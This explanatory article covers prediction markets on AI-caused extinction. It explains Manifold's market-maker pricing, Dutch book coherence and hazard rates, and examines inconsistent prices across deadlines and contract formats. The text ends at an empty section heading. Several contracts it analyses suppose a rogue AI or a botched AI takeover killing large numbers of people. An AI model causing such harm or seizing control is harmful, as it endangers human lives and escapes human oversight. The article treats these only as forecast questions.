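# Prediction markets on AI extinction: why prices for different dates disagree and how to read them

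## What does a market on AI extinction trade?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell claims on future events. Each claim pays a fixed sum if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price depends on how likely traders think the event is. Most of the money is bet on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, and a small share on human extinction. On Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market on any question, users have opened contracts on whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity before 2030, 2060, 2100 and other dates as late as 3000.

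If AI wipes out humanity before 2030, it has also done so before 2100, so extinction before 2100 must be at least as likely as extinction before 2030. Prices on Manifold have sometimes implied the opposite, and some have barely differed between deadlines spread across most of a century. Both patterns depend a good deal on what traders hold and how the site calculates the number beside each question.

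### Shares, prices and resolution

A contract is a bet on whether a stated event happens by a deadline. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a NO share pays the opposite. *Maniswap*, Manifold Markets' account of its pricing system, uses the example of rain in Manhattan on a given day in May. If it rains, each YES share pays a dollar and each NO share becomes worthless.

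Exactly one of the two shares pays out, so a YES and a NO together are always worth $1, and their prices have to sum to $1. The essay *Designing Prediction Markets* takes this as the first constraint on anyone who quotes prices. Suppose YES cost 10 cents and NO cost 85. Anyone could buy one of each for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever the outcome. Traders would keep doing this until the prices summed to $1.

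Reading a price as a probability relies on expected value. Suppose YES trades at 35 cents. Someone who gives rain a 50% chance values a YES share at 50 cents, so they expect to gain on average by buying it. Someone who gives rain a 20% chance values a NO share at 80 cents and expects to gain by buying it for 65. The first kind of buyer pushes the YES price up, the second pushes it down, and the price where it settles is the implied probability, here 35%. This assumes that traders expect to collect their winnings, and soon enough to care, which is a safe assumption for rain in Manhattan.

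Someone also has to resolve the contract by deciding whether the event happened, and on Manifold this is the person who created it. Under the rules in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, which go back to 2022, the creator can choose YES, NO or a percentage. A contract that resolves at 30% pays 0.30 for each YES share and 0.70 for each NO share. The creator can also choose N/A, which cancels the contract. The site then reverses every trade and returns the stakes, so even a trader who bought at 5 and sold at 10 long before has to give up the gain. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* planned to cancel the contract only temporarily, returning the stakes after about a week and having someone restore all the positions in 2060.

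A contract's detailed terms can matter more than its title. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a contract on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be "out of power" by a given date. Its terms covered resignation and detention, but also his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and the columnist wonders whether that would include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in an elevator for half an hour. On the two largest real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, such cases are settled differently. Kalshi's staff decide them, while on Polymarket holders of a crypto token named UMA vote on them.

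### How Manifold sets a price

Manifold uses a play-money currency called mana. Users can buy mana with real money or earn it on the site, but they cannot convert it back into cash. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) noted that they could donate it to charities.

People can trade on Manifold without another trader on the other side because every contract has an automated market maker. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* describes a market maker of this kind as a bot that keeps a stock of every outcome and can always offer a price. The stock is a pool of YES and NO shares, and their mix sets the price.

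In the simplest version the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, the bot keeps the product y × n constant, and the YES price is n / (y + n). Manifold Markets works through a case with 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares. The product is 6 and the price is 2/5, or 40%. Now a trader spends $1 on YES:

1. The bot turns the dollar into one YES share and one NO share and adds both to the pool, which now holds 4 and 3.
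2. It takes out as many YES shares as will bring the product back to 6. That is 2 shares, and the trader gets them.
3. The pool is left with 2 YES shares and 3 NO shares, so the price is now 3/5, or 60%.

One dollar moved the implied probability of the event by 20 percentage points. In a pool with 300 YES shares and 200 NO shares, the same dollar would have moved it from 40% to about 40.2%. The second pool has more liquidity, meaning people can trade more in it without moving the price much.

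Manifold's version, which it adopted for yes-or-no questions in March 2022, also lets the creator pick a starting probability p. The bot holds y^p × n^(1 − p) constant, so a contract can open at 5% with equal numbers of both shares. The YES price becomes pn / (pn + (1 − p)y). This makes a large difference for unlikely events. Creators in 2022 paid 100 mana to open a contract, and the fee went into the pool. If a contract opens at 5% on those terms, a bet of 10 mana on YES lifts the price to about 26%, ignoring trading fees. Someone who thinks 5% was right must then bet about 84 mana on NO to bring the price back down, and will make 10 mana if NO wins. Raising a low price takes less mana than lowering it again because YES shares are cheap, while NO shares cost most of what they pay out if NO wins.

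A contract with few traders can stand at almost any price, because a bet of a few mana can move it and, if nobody trades, it stays where the creator set it. Ihor Kendiukhov, who has opened several Manifold contracts about AI doom, wrote in *AI Doom Markets* that the probabilities on a new one, about which organization would build the AI that wipes out humanity, were meaningless because nobody had traded it yet. What looks like the same contract, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, had apparently drawn 9 traders and 496 mana of trading by May 2026. Five of its answers, from Meta to a terrorist group with open-source tools, stood at exactly 20%, which looks more like a default than a considered view. According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, bets of about 300 mana, worth some $3, were enough to make the price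 of another thinly traded contract spike.

Each contract has its own pool, and the software doesn't connect the pool for "before 2030" with the pool for "before 2100". If both start as the toy pool of 3 and 2, and someone spends a dollar on the earlier date, the price for 2030 rises to 60% while the price for 2100 stays at 40% until someone trades that contract.

### Order books and real money

Polymarket and Kalshi use an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. A trade takes place when someone accepts an offer on the list, so no one can trade when the list is empty. In late 2026, for instance, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* could buy YES on a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents, and NO for 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, so the highest offer to buy YES was 62.7 cents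 and the lowest offer to sell it was 68.3 cents. Because of this gap, buying both YES and NO cost $1.056, although a pair is worth a dollar. The headline figure of 65.5% was the midpoint of the gap. An order book with few traders has a wide gap, which a reader can see, whereas Manifold's bot gives one number however few people have traded.

As of late 2026, neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list a contract on human extinction by AI, or on a lesser catastrophe caused by AI. The AI questions they do list are commercial, such as Anthropic's valuation or whether "the AI bubble" will burst by the end of the year. Polymarket's traders gave a burst a 6% chance in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Questions of public importance are a sideline for both companies. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*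 (2026) puts sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sport, crypto prices and elections at over 80% of Polymarket's.

Kalshi's own policy is also an obstacle. Kalshi's *Prohibited Markets* explains that federal rules forbid regulated American exchanges from listing contracts that relate to terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. Extinction is not on that list, but Kalshi's *Banned markets* says the company also doesn't offer "death markets", which would probably rule out a contract on human extinction. Kalshi has enforced this ban even when doing so hurt its reputation. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, it had taken $54 million in bets on when Khamenei would lose power, and after air strikes killed him in February 2026 it cancelled and refunded them, which angered people who had bet correctly. The rules could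 still change. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* describes changes that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, proposed in June 2026 to how it reviews such contracts.

Polymarket has been more willing to take bets on war and death, but it has still withdrawn a contract on a catastrophe. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reported that the exchange listed a question on when a nuclear weapon would next detonate, took close to a million dollars in trades within a few hours, and then removed the page entirely.

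People who want to bet dollars on AI doom have instead done so privately. The economist Bryan Caplan made one such bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks it very likely that AI will kill everyone. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second, made in 2026. Caplan has paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. These terms give a rough idea of what each of them believes, but they aren't a market price because only two people agreed on them.

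### Metaculus, where nobody trades

Metaculus is not a market, though it often appears beside Manifold in discussions of AI risk and its numbers look similar. Forecasters enter a probability, or a probability distribution over dates, and stake nothing. The site scores their accuracy once the answer is known and keeps a record of each forecaster's performance. Its "community prediction" combines the individual forecasts, giving some people more weight than others, as AI Impacts explains.

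A typical question there is Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), on when the last human would die in that case. When 66 people had answered it, their combined forecast had a median of 2046, a lower quartile of 2032 and an upper quartile of 2101. There are no shares to buy, so a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd can add another forecast but cannot profit by correcting it. Forecasters also don't have money tied up in the question until 2300.

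### The main contracts on Manifold

Three contracts come up again and again.

James Dillard, a Manifold user, opened the market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100". According to his creator page, *Markets by James Dillard*, 814 people had traded it by June 2026, which is a lot for a market on this subject. It resolves YES if AI has wiped out humanity by the deadline and NO if it hasn't. Under Manifold's usual practice, Dillard would decide how it resolves.

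Martin Randall, another user, opened a contract on the same event with the deadline at 2030.

Yudkowsky's contract also has 2030 as its date and covers the same event as Randall's. But he wrote it to resolve N/A in 2027, three years before anyone can know the answer, so its traders stand to collect something different from traders in Randall's contract.

The phrase "wipe out humanity" needs a definition. A related contract on Manifold, about extinction from any cause before 2030, borrows one from Metaculus. It defines humans as biological creatures that are descended through live births from the humans of about the year 2000, or that can have fertile offspring with them. The contract resolves NO if even one such human is alive anywhere on January 1, 2030. AIs and software emulations of human minds do not count, so it would resolve YES if every person had moved into a computer. The written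 rule covers only the NO case. When Randall objected in the comments that the title led one to expect a YES otherwise, a user named jack replied that this was certainly the intent, but that he couldn't promise anyone would be able to carry it out.

Manifold also has contracts on extinction by AI before 2060, 2080 and 2150. A user named Nick Allen has added one for each century from 2200 to 3000, and few people have traded those.

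## What must hold between the prices for different dates?

Manifold's contracts on extinction by AI before 2030, 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 form a deadline ladder, a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. Polymarket has many such ladders. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) collected 338 ladders on geopolitical events, including one on whether the United States would strike Iran by each of 63 dates in 2026.

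AI could wipe out humanity before 2100 by doing it before 2030 or by doing it between 2030 and 2100. It can't do both, so the probabilities add:

P(before 2100) = P(before 2030) + P(between 2030 and 2100)

The last term cannot be negative, so extinction by the later date is at least as likely as extinction by the earlier one. The two probabilities are equal only if there is no chance of extinction in the 70 years between. Prices are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. If a ladder has an inversion, meaning a later deadline is priced below an earlier one, its prices are not coherent.

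### Two trades that cannot lose

Traders may not think about any of this when they set prices, so the rule needs a separate argument for prices. The argument is that an inversion lets someone make money whatever happens.

Suppose "before 2030" trades at a = 12% and "before 2100" at b = 9%. A trader buys one YES share on the later date for b and one NO share on the earlier date for 1 − a. The pair costs 1 − (a − b), or 97 cents.

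| What happens | YES on the late date pays | NO on the early date pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event before the early date | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Event between the dates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No event by the late date | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The trader pays 97 cents and gets back at least a dollar, or two dollars if the event happens between the two dates. If enough people make these trades, they push the late price up and the early price down until the inversion is gone.

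When the later date has the higher price, such as 12% against 9% for the earlier date, the same pair costs $1.03 and is an ordinary bet. The trader risks 3 cents to receive an extra dollar if the event falls between the dates.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the argument for any two contracts where a YES on one guarantees a YES on the other. Their example is the 2028 American presidential election. If J.D. Vance wins, a Republican wins, so someone who holds YES on "a Republican" and NO on "Vance" collects at least a dollar. (They describe the payoff as exactly one, but it is two if a different Republican wins.)

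On Polymarket, where people trade for real money and usually don't wait long for the outcome, prices mostly obey the rule. Fan and colleagues checked 12,573 cases, each consisting of one ladder of deadlines on one day, and found a later deadline priced more than two cents below an earlier one in only 0.6% of them.

### What the argument assumes

The two contracts have to concern the same event, and similar titles don't guarantee that. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus, describes one contract on whether an AI disaster would kill at least 100,000 people before 2029. Another, on whether AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, stood higher, at 32%, despite its higher death threshold. The second contract also counts economic damage and deliberate use of AI to do harm, so it can resolve YES even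 if the first resolves NO.

Both contracts also have to pay in every outcome. If a creator cancels one of them, the trader is left with a single bet that can lose. Extinction causes a more basic problem, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar in the top row of the table. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, notes that the odds people accept can depend on how much money is worth to them in each outcome, as well as on how likely they think that outcome is. Someone who cares only about money they can spend has no reason to buy the late YES share, which is half of the pair.

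Finally, the argument treats a dollar in 2030 as worth a dollar today. The trader has to wait only until 2030, not the later deadline, because by then either the event has happened and the late YES share has paid, or it hasn't and the early NO share has. But the trader can't use the 97 cents in the meantime. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also reduce the profit, so Gebele and Matthes treat an inversion as a sure profit only if it is larger than the cost of both trades.

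### Causes and death tolls

Prices are also constrained when two contracts share a deadline but one event is a special case of the other. Extinction by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause by the same date. Similarly, a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the higher toll cannot be more likely. Manifold's prices have broken this last rule. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a price of 56% for an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029, but 55% for one killing at least 1,000. Each contract had fewer than 15 traders, and the one-point gap is small enough that it could be accidental.

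Some pairs of contracts have no required price order. The same post lists a contract at 44% on AI killing a million people or causing $1 trillion of damage before 2070. The 32% contract covers a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. A disaster in 2029 that caused $200 billion of damage and killed fewer than a million people would satisfy the 2030 contract but not the 2070 one. A disaster in 2050 could satisfy only the 2070 contract, so either contract could have the higher probability.

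If the contracts define an AI disaster in the same way, any disaster before 2030 that is big enough for the 2070 contract is also big enough for the 2030 one. Disasters before 2030 can therefore account for at most 32 of the 2070 contract's 44 points, and at least 12 must come from disasters in 2030 or later.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and the Dutch book

In philosophy, a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey remarked in passing that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and built a theory of probability on it.

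De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, imagines a person who names a price for a ticket that pays 100 lire if some event happens, and will then buy or sell any number of tickets at that price. If the person prices a win, a draw and a loss in a match at 40, 20 and 30 lire, a competitor can buy all three tickets for 90 lire and be certain to collect 100. If the prices are 50, 20 and 40, the competitor can sell all three for 110 and pay out 100. Neither trade guarantees a profit if the prices sum to 100. De Finetti concludes that when an event consists of several mutually exclusive events, its price must equal the sum of theirs.

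By the same rule, the price for 2100 must equal the price for 2030 plus the price of a ticket on extinction between the two dates. If the prices are inverted, with 2030 at 12% and 2100 at 9%, that ticket would have to cost minus 3 cents. Anyone willing to trade at those prices would in effect be paying people to take a ticket that might be worth a dollar.

De Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they leave no opening for a Dutch book (*La prévision*, 1937, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem in 1955. If someone's betting odds obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees them a loss. A single ladder is therefore coherent if its prices lie between 0 and 1 and never fall as the deadline moves later.

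The test is easy to pass, though. Prices of 1%, 2% and 3% for successive dates pass, and so do prices of 90%, 95% and 99%. De Finetti compared the laws of probability to formal logic. Someone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes must logically conclude that Socrates is a snake, but logic cannot determine whether Socrates is a man or a tree.

Philosophers still argue about whether a Dutch book shows that a person is irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the loss is certain only if the bets are placed and settled, and a person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet. This objection matters less for Manifold, where the bot has to trade with anyone.

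It also isn't clear whose beliefs, if anyone's, are incoherent when prices are inverted. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, treat the absence of sure profits as a form of rationality that belongs to the market as a whole. If the people who trade the 2030 contract are more worried about AI than the people who trade the 2100 one, the prices can be out of order even if every trader's beliefs are coherent.

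### From prices to yearly risk

Each price in a ladder covers the whole period from now to its deadline, which makes it hard to see when traders expect the danger to come. This is easier to see from the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose that in January 2027 a ladder stands at 3% for extinction before 2030, 10% before 2040 and 15% before 2100. The chances of getting through to those dates are then 97%, 90% and 85%. To reach 2040, humanity first has to reach 2030, so the chance of getting through the 2030s alone is 90/97, or 92.8%. If the risk is the same in each of those ten years, the hazard rate h satisfies (1 − h)^10 = 0.928, which gives about 0.75% a year. In general, with F(D) for the probability of the event before date D:

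h = 1 − [(1 − F(D₂)) / (1 − F(D₁))]^(1 / (D₂ − D₁))

| Period | Length | Chance of getting through it | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2029 | 3 years | 97.0% | 1.0% a year |
| 2030 to 2039 | 10 years | 92.8% | 0.75% a year |
| 2040 to 2099 | 60 years | 94.4% | 0.10% a year |

The risk per year is about a tenth as high after 2040 as before 2030. The price rises by five points in the later period and by three in the earlier one, but the later period is much longer.

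These rates are averages. Fan and colleagues likewise assume a constant daily chance between one deadline and the next, because the prices alone don't show how the risk is spread within a period. If all the risk between 2040 and 2100 fell in the 2040s, at about 0.57% a year, the price for 2100 would be the same. They also found that only about an eighth of the information in Polymarket's prices was about when an event would happen rather than whether it would, which is a reason to trust how prices spread the risk across dates less than the overall level of risk they imply.

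The conversion works for forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Assuming slow progress in AI, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The forecast rises by about one percentage point in the 20 years after 2030 and by another in the 50 years after 2050, so the hazard rate falls from about 0.046% a year to 0.020%.

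### What survival does to the later prices

If people are still trading in 2030, they know that extinction before 2030 did not happen. That should lower the price of every later contract, even if they have learned nothing else. If humanity has survived to date s, the probability of extinction before a later date D becomes:

(F(D) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator removes the risk that has passed, and the denominator rescales what is left. In the example, reaching 2030 lowers the price for 2040 from 10% to (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.97, or about 7.2%. The price for 2100 drops from 15% to about 12.4%. The hazard rate for the 2030s is still 0.75% a year, and neither fall means traders have become more optimistic about AI.

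This is a case of conditioning, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, credits the philosopher David Lewis with a Dutch book argument for planning to update this way. The numbers above are enough for an example of how such a book can work. Suppose a bookmaker quotes 3% for 2030 and 10% for 2040, and promises that if 2030 arrives safely the price for 2040 will still be 10%. A trader does the following:

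1. Today the trader buys one YES share on 2040 for 10 cents, and nine-tenths of a NO share on 2030 for 87.3 cents. The total is 97.3 cents.
2. If the event happens before 2030, the YES share pays a dollar.
3. If it doesn't, the NO holding pays 90 cents, and the trader sells the YES share back to the bookmaker for 10 cents. That is also a dollar.

The bookmaker loses 2.7 cents either way. A promise to reprice the 2040 contract at 7.2% would remove the trader's sure profit. All this still assumes that a payout after extinction is worth something.

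By 2030, traders will also know how capable AI systems have become and how well people control them, and that news could easily move the price more than survival does. The formula gives the price to expect if none of that news changes anyone's mind.

### Flat ladders

Prices can be the same for every date and still be coherent, since the rule only forbids them from falling as the date gets later. Read as probabilities, equal prices imply no chance of extinction between the earliest date and the latest. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that, at the time of writing, Manifold's prices for extinction by AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. It interprets this as a sign that traders thought such a disaster unlikely between 2060 and 2150.

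Nearly equal prices for distant dates imply an implausibly sharp fall in the yearly risk. A price of 12% for 2060 implies a risk of about 0.36% a year over the 35 years or so before it. If the price for 2150 is 13%, the risk from 2060 onwards is about 0.013% a year, nearly thirty times lower. By the survival formula, if AI has not caused extinction by 2060, the chance that it does so over the next 90 years is only about 1.1%, and it would be zero if the two prices were equal.

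A person could reasonably believe something close to this. They might think there will be a single critical period, when people first build AI that is able to overpower them. Either it does so fairly soon, or people keep control and the danger is largely over. If c is the chance that the critical period ends in extinction, and G(D) is the chance that it has come and gone before date D, then roughly

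F(D) = c × G(D)

The curve rises during the years when people expect the critical period and levels off at c. A ladder that is flat from 2060 onwards is correct for anyone who is almost sure that the critical period will be over by then.

Prices of 12% for 2060 and 13% for 2150 imply that if AI causes extinction before 2150, there is a 92% chance (12/13) that it does so before 2060. A trader who agrees with the 13% but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such an extinction would come after 2060 should price 2060 at 10.4%. If AI systems built after the critical period also carry a risk of extinction, prices should keep rising for later dates.

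Polymarket's Iran ladder had a similar shape over a much shorter time. According to Fan and colleagues, the prices on February 21, 2026 were 20% for a strike by February 28, 63% for one by March 31 and 75% for one by December 31. These prices imply a daily risk of about 3% for the first week, 2.5% in March and 0.14% for the rest of the year. Traders evidently thought that if a strike was coming, it would probably come soon, and it came on February 28.

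Some evidence suggests that forecasters expect a critical period for AI. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that Metaculus forecasters, asked when an AI catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity if one ever did, considered 2027 to 2030 the most likely years. But a forecast can peak early and still leave a lot of probability for later. The Metaculus forecast for the date of an AI-caused extinction put a quarter of its probability after 2101, so a ladder of prices built from it would still be rising in the twenty-second century.

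## How inconsistent are the actual prices?

The LessWrong survey that compares Manifold with Metaculus gives prices for many of these contracts at about the same time. That was probably early 2025, because the survey's summary of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* seems to reflect a clarification that the contract's creator made on February 6, 2025, about how large a part the AI must play in the disaster. Other prices come from copies of individual pages saved between March 2025 and June 2026. In the table, "date seen" is the date of the copy.

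| Event | Deadline | YES price | Traders | Date seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI (Yudkowsky's contract) | 2030 | 13% | – | early 2025 |
| Extinction by AI (Randall's contract) | 2030 | 5% | – | early 2025 |
| Extinction by AI (four contracts) | 2060, 2080, 2100, 2150 | each 12% to 13% | – | early 2025 |
| Extinction by AI (Dillard's contract) | 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 12, 2026 |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months | 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 16, 2025 |
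| AI disaster kills at least 1,000 | 2029 | 55% | under 15 | early 2025 |
| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 | 2029 | 56% | under 15 | early 2025 |
| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 | 2040 | 36% | – | April 15, 2025 |
| Rogue AI kills at least a million | 2040 | 10% | 3 | April 8, 2025 |
| Rogue AI kills at least a million | 2045 | 24% | 3 | April 14, 2025 |
| Rogue AI kills at least a million (multiple choice) | 2040 | 15% | 8 | February 7, 2026 |
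| Rogue AI kills at least a million (multiple choice) | 2045 | 22% | 8 | February 7, 2026 |
| Rogue AI kills at least a million (multiple choice) | 2100 | 78% | 8 | February 7, 2026 |
| Botched AI takeover kills over 100 | 2050 | 27% | 54 | June 10, 2026 |

Dillard's contract is probably the one behind the survey's price for 2100. If so, its price rose by only a point or two in more than a year. The contract has also been traded far more than the contracts on smaller disasters. Accrue, a site that lists Manifold contracts, shows its volume as $4.2 million, which presumably means 4.2 million mana. The contract on a rogue AI killing a million people before 2045 had a volume of 90 mana.

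Some of these prices fall as the deadline gets later, and some pairs of contracts imply different probabilities for the same date. Other pairs seem contradictory but cover different events. The flat prices from 2060 to 2150 are coherent but extreme.

### Later dates at lower prices

The four extinction prices from 2060 to 2150 are all between 12% and 13%, so if an earlier date is priced above a later one, the gap is at most one percentage point. Whether the 2030 price is higher than the later ones depends on which contract is used. Randall's 5% is lower than all of them. Yudkowsky's 13% is at least as high as all of them and may be a point higher than some. But a trader couldn't turn that point into a sure profit, because Yudkowsky wrote his contract to resolve N/A in 2027.

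Comparing prices recorded at different times can also suggest an inversion that never existed. Dillard's contract for 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, and the contract for 2150 stood at no more than 13% in early 2025. Traders may have become slightly more worried in between, and the price for 2150 may have risen too.

The largest apparent inversion is in contracts on disasters smaller than extinction. A user named scrooge mcduck opened two series on how many people an AI disaster will kill, one for the years before 2029 and one for the years before 2040. In early 2025, the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%. On April 15, 2025, the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2040 was 36%, according to Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, which lists the whole 2040 series. That is 20 points lower, even though the period is eleven years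 longer. If both prices had been available at once, someone could have bought YES on 2040 for 36 cents and NO on 2029 for 44 cents, spending 80 cents in total and being certain to get back at least a dollar.

The two series appear to have the same terms. In both, the AI has to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and a disaster does not count if the AI was following an authorized human's orders. But the prices are probably weeks apart, so someone may have corrected the first before the second appeared.

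The 56% is more likely to be the mistake. It was also one point higher than the price for 1,000 deaths before 2029. The two prices for 1,000 deaths, 55% before 2029 and 60% before 2040, were in the correct order, so a single bad price would explain both the 20-point gap and the one-point gap. In a pool that began with 100 YES and 100 NO shares, a bet of only about 38 mana (about 38 cents) raises the price from 36% to 56%.

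The 2040 series was in order throughout, with the price falling each time the death toll rose tenfold. It started at 78% for 100 deaths, then fell to 60%, 36%, 29%, 25%, 18%, 16% and finally 7% for a billion deaths. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* describes the series as an attempt to trace a curve, and suggests it should look something like a power law, in which disasters become rarer at a steady rate as the toll rises. The actual steps were uneven. Going from 10 million deaths to 100 million lowered the price by only a ninth, while going from 100 million to a billion more than halved it. People seem to have priced each contract without much attention to its neighbours.

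The one-point gap between 10,000 and 1,000 deaths is therefore the only inversion between contracts with matching terms and prices from the same time. Fan and colleagues would not have counted it in their tally of inversions on Polymarket, which includes only gaps of more than two cents. Among extinction contracts with the same terms, none with a later date is priced clearly below one with an earlier date.

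### Two prices for the same date

Prices disagree by much more when two contracts cover the same years. Yudkowsky's contract was at 13% and Randall's at 5%, although both are about AI wiping out humanity before 2030. The survey suggests that traders have more reason to bet NO in Randall's contract, and that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to come across his. It doesn't conclude that his price is too high, because his traders may also know more about AI safety.

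If the audience matters this much, the prices are closer to the results of two polls of different groups, which can disagree for years without either poll being wrong. scrooge mcduck thinks that extinction contracts "trade more like opinion polls", and a commenter on Kendiukhov's list of AI doom contracts calls many of them "mana-weighted polls".

Other contracts can help show which of the two prices is out of line. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to happen in less than three months. An extinction that fast would also meet this condition. The contract stood at 5% in March 2025, which fits Randall's price but is eight points below Yudkowsky's 13%. A slow extinction wouldn't count, so the 5% and 13% prices could be consistent, but only if more than half of the 13% came from extinctions that never kill more than 5% of humans in less than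 three months.

A comment on that page, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, gives a different reason for a low price. He expects that if AI kills half a billion people, it will most likely kill everyone, so the contract is in practice a bet on the narrower case in which that many people die and Manifold can still pay out. Another user asked him why deaths should jump from none to everyone, with so little in between. Extinction counts under a literal reading of the title, but a trader who ignores outcomes in which nobody collects would price only the narrower case.

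The contract on an AI disaster killing a billion people before 2040 supports the same conclusion. It stood at 7% in April 2025. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky's price implied a 13% chance of AI killing all eight billion before 2030. The death-toll series excludes disasters that a human ordered, but these would have to make up nearly half of the 13% to explain the gap. Randall's 5% is compatible with the 7%.

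Randall's contract also conflicts with Manifold's contract on extinction from any cause before 2030, which should cost at least as much. The user jack, who seems to have created the any-cause contract, noted in a comment that it cost less and wasn't surprised. One reason jack gave was the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more likely than the general event it belongs to. "AI wipes out humanity" sounds more like a story than "no humans are alive in 2030" does. The other reason was that traders have poor incentives to be accurate about extinction.

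The comment doesn't give the size of the gap. The comment probably dates from around 2023, since another user in the same discussion mentions the "next seven years". A small gap would be easy to explain. jack considers AI a much bigger threat to humanity's survival than any other, and someone with that view should price the two contracts almost equally. An error of a point or two in either price is then enough to put them in the wrong order.

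### One question in two formats

A user named Yaqubali asked the same question on Manifold with two deadlines. *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* before 2040 stood at 10% on April 8, 2025, and the contract with the same wording for 2045 stood at 24% on April 14. Each had three traders.

The other format, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, is a single multiple-choice contract. Traders buy shares in one of eight answers, and only the earliest correct date wins. If a rogue AI kills a million people in 2028, the answer "2030" wins and the others pay nothing. The price for a deadline is the sum of the prices of all answers up to and including that date.

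| Answer | Price of the answer | Sum up to this date |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 3% |
| 2035 | 7% | 10% |
| 2040 | 5% | 15% |
| 2045 | 7% | 22% |
| 2050 | 14% | 36% |
| 2075 | 11% | 47% |
| 2100 | 31% | 78% |
| Never | 22% | – |

For 2040, the separate contract gave 10% and the multiple-choice contract 15%. For 2045, the separate contract gave 24% and the multiple-choice contract 22%. Both formats use the same three conditions. The AI must act in a way its operators could not reasonably have predicted, deaths resulting from human decisions don't count, and incidents within 365 days of each other are combined.

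Each gap would allow a trade that cannot lose money if the prices did not move. For 2040, a trader could buy YES on the separate contract for 10 cents and one share of every multiple-choice answer from "2045" to "Never" for 85 cents. The whole set costs 95 cents, and exactly one of these shares pays a dollar. For 2045, the trader would instead buy NO on the separate contract for 76 cents and the four answers up to "2045" for 22 cents, or 98 cents in total. In contracts this small, the trader's own purchases would move the prices enough to remove most of the gain. The first trade could also take until 2100 to pay, since the multiple-choice contract stays open until the event happens or the century ends.

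The disagreement is clearer for the five years from 2040 to 2045 than for either deadline. The separate contracts imply a 14% probability of extinction in that period (24% minus 10%), while the multiple-choice contract implies 7%. These correspond to hazard rates of about 3.3% and 1.7% a year. The separate contracts also imply that the yearly risk is nearly five times as high in the early 2040s as before 2040. Checking only for inversions, where a later deadline has a lower price than an earlier one, would not reveal these problems because the separate contracts' prices rise with the deadline.

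In the multiple-choice format, a later deadline cannot have a lower price than an earlier one, because each later deadline adds another answer to the sum and no answer can have a negative price. But the format does not make the prices well informed. Copies of Manifold's page from June 6, 2025 and February 7, 2026 show the same prices, the same eight traders and the same volume of 338 mana, so apparently nobody traded the contract in those eight months.

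### Similar titles, different events

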